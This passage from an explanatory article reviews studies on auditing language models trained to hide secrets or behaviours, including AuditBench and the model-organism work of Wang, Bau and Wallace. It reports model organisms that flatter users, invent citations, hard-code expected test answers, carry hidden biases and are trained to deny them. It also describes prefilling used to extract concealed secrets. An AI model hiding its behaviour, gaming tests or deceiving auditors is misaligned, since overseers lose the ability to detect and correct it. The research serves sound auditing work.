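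The lens did less well when the prompts demanded the secret directly. Models usually refuse such demands, and Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse without using its secret. Prefilling worked best in that test. In this method, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Prefilling and a related method, in which the model writes the user's next message, exceeded 90% success on the gender and the encoded instructions. Every tool largely failed on the secret word, and the researchers found that training had strongly suppressed the English word itself. Asking for it in another language improved the prefilling results.

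Prefilling also needs some luck or tuning. When the researchers tried ten openings for the gender model, success on the validation questions ranged from 45% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. The lens similarly requires choosing which layer and positions to decode. The researchers made these choices knowing what kind of secret the model had, which an auditor of a new model would not know.

### Finding a hidden behaviour

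A secret word is an ideal target for the lens because it is in the model's vocabulary. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder problem. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess to it.

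An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with each model and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding the logit lens helped little on any type of model, and sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into features with written descriptions, did no better overall. Adding vectors meant to make the model more honest reduced success to 22.3%, because the model then reported faults it didn't have.

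The best tools used no information from inside the model. They asked another language model to write many varied prompts and returned all the replies to the agent. Using these prompts with raw text completion, where the model continues a text outside the chat format, raised success to 58.0%. Raw text completion without these prompts did no better than chat, since the agent never used it in two thirds of the runs.

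The lens may have done poorly partly because of how Sheshadri and colleagues built the tool. The agent couldn't choose what to decode. It received readings from layer 50 of 80 on 50 fixed prompts, many of which may not have triggered the hidden behaviour. The tool also kept only positions where the lens and the final output differed by a KL divergence of more than 12. This filter picks out words that the final output suppresses, but it also picks out hidden states that the lens decodes badly.

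The agent can also fail to use evidence it has seen. One model wrote the expected test answers into its code instead of solving the problem. The agent saw features related to competitive programming from the model's sparse autoencoder, but it asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. On a model biased against AI regulation, features about government and regulation did help, raising success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, though automatically written prompts did better, at 15 in 16.

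### How much depends on the test model

Results also varied with how the researchers had trained the models in AuditBench. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type, which had been trained on documents. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which had been trained on conversations and then explicitly penalised for confessing. On those models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

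Cywiński and colleagues had run into the same problem with the lens itself. In an early version of their work, two of their model organisms were trained only on text related to the secret. This made the secret so prominent in the hidden states that the internal tools found the secret word unrealistically well. In the final version, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe the opposite error, where careless training makes a behaviour harder to read. They started with 80 published versions of a small Gemma 2 model, each trained to recommend buying or not buying a car according to a hidden rule. The original training had targeted the right answers directly and damaged the models' ability to chat. The researchers retrained each model with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected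 answers, which preserved much more of that ability.

They then tested nine ways of recovering the rule. In most of them, a language model saw ten decisions and the output of one tool and wrote down a rule, which another model applied to 90 new cars. For one model, the accuracy of the rules recovered with the logit lens rose from 0.56 to 0.76 after retraining. The brand was the most important part of this model's rule. Where the model rejected a BMW, the average rank of the word "BMW" in the lens went from 22.6 to 7.9. Four of five runs found a rule based only on price before the retraining, while four of five also included the brand afterward.

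These two figures leave out the best and the worst of the five runs. With all five included, the averages are 0.60 and 0.72, so the gain shrinks from 20 points to 12. Wang and colleagues present this model as an illustration. Their evidence from all 80 models is more indirect: models that regained more general ability through retraining tended to show a larger gain in recovery with the lens. Changes in ability and naturalness accounted for 25% of the variation in those gains, beyond what the depth of the hidden rule explained. This doesn't establish that recovery rose on average, or that the regained ability caused the gains.

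Such a correlation can easily mislead. In one check that compared the original models with each other, the more capable models were easier to audit with almost every tool. The same was true for an auditor who saw only the ten decisions, which can't depend on how well the model chats. This happened because some hidden rules were simpler than others, and a simple rule is easier to guess and does less damage when a model learns it. Comparing each model with its own retrained version avoids this problem because the rule stays the same.

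A second set of 19 small models gave similar results. One group of five brings up submarines whenever the conversation turns to military matters. In the three DPO models in that group, the logit lens gave related words four to five times as much probability as in the other two. Even the highest probability was below 0.1%, so an auditor would have to look well beyond the top-ranked token.

The two studies partly disagree about how to make test models realistic. Wang and colleagues advise against adding general conversation unless there is a specific reason to, because it left recognisable habits in the models' written reasoning, such as more bullet points. Cywiński and colleagues needed it to remove a mark from the hidden states.

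Wang and colleagues also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with biases in medical decisions and audited 163 of them, this time using the Jacobian lens. For a bias that gave Asian patients lower doses, the lens showed more words related to the bias in more accurate medical models. For a bias in diagnosing women, it showed fewer in models with better chat ability. The models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning in 79% of biased answers for race, 44% for gender and 9% for age. An auditor without tools for inspecting the models' internals did best where the models mentioned the bias most often.
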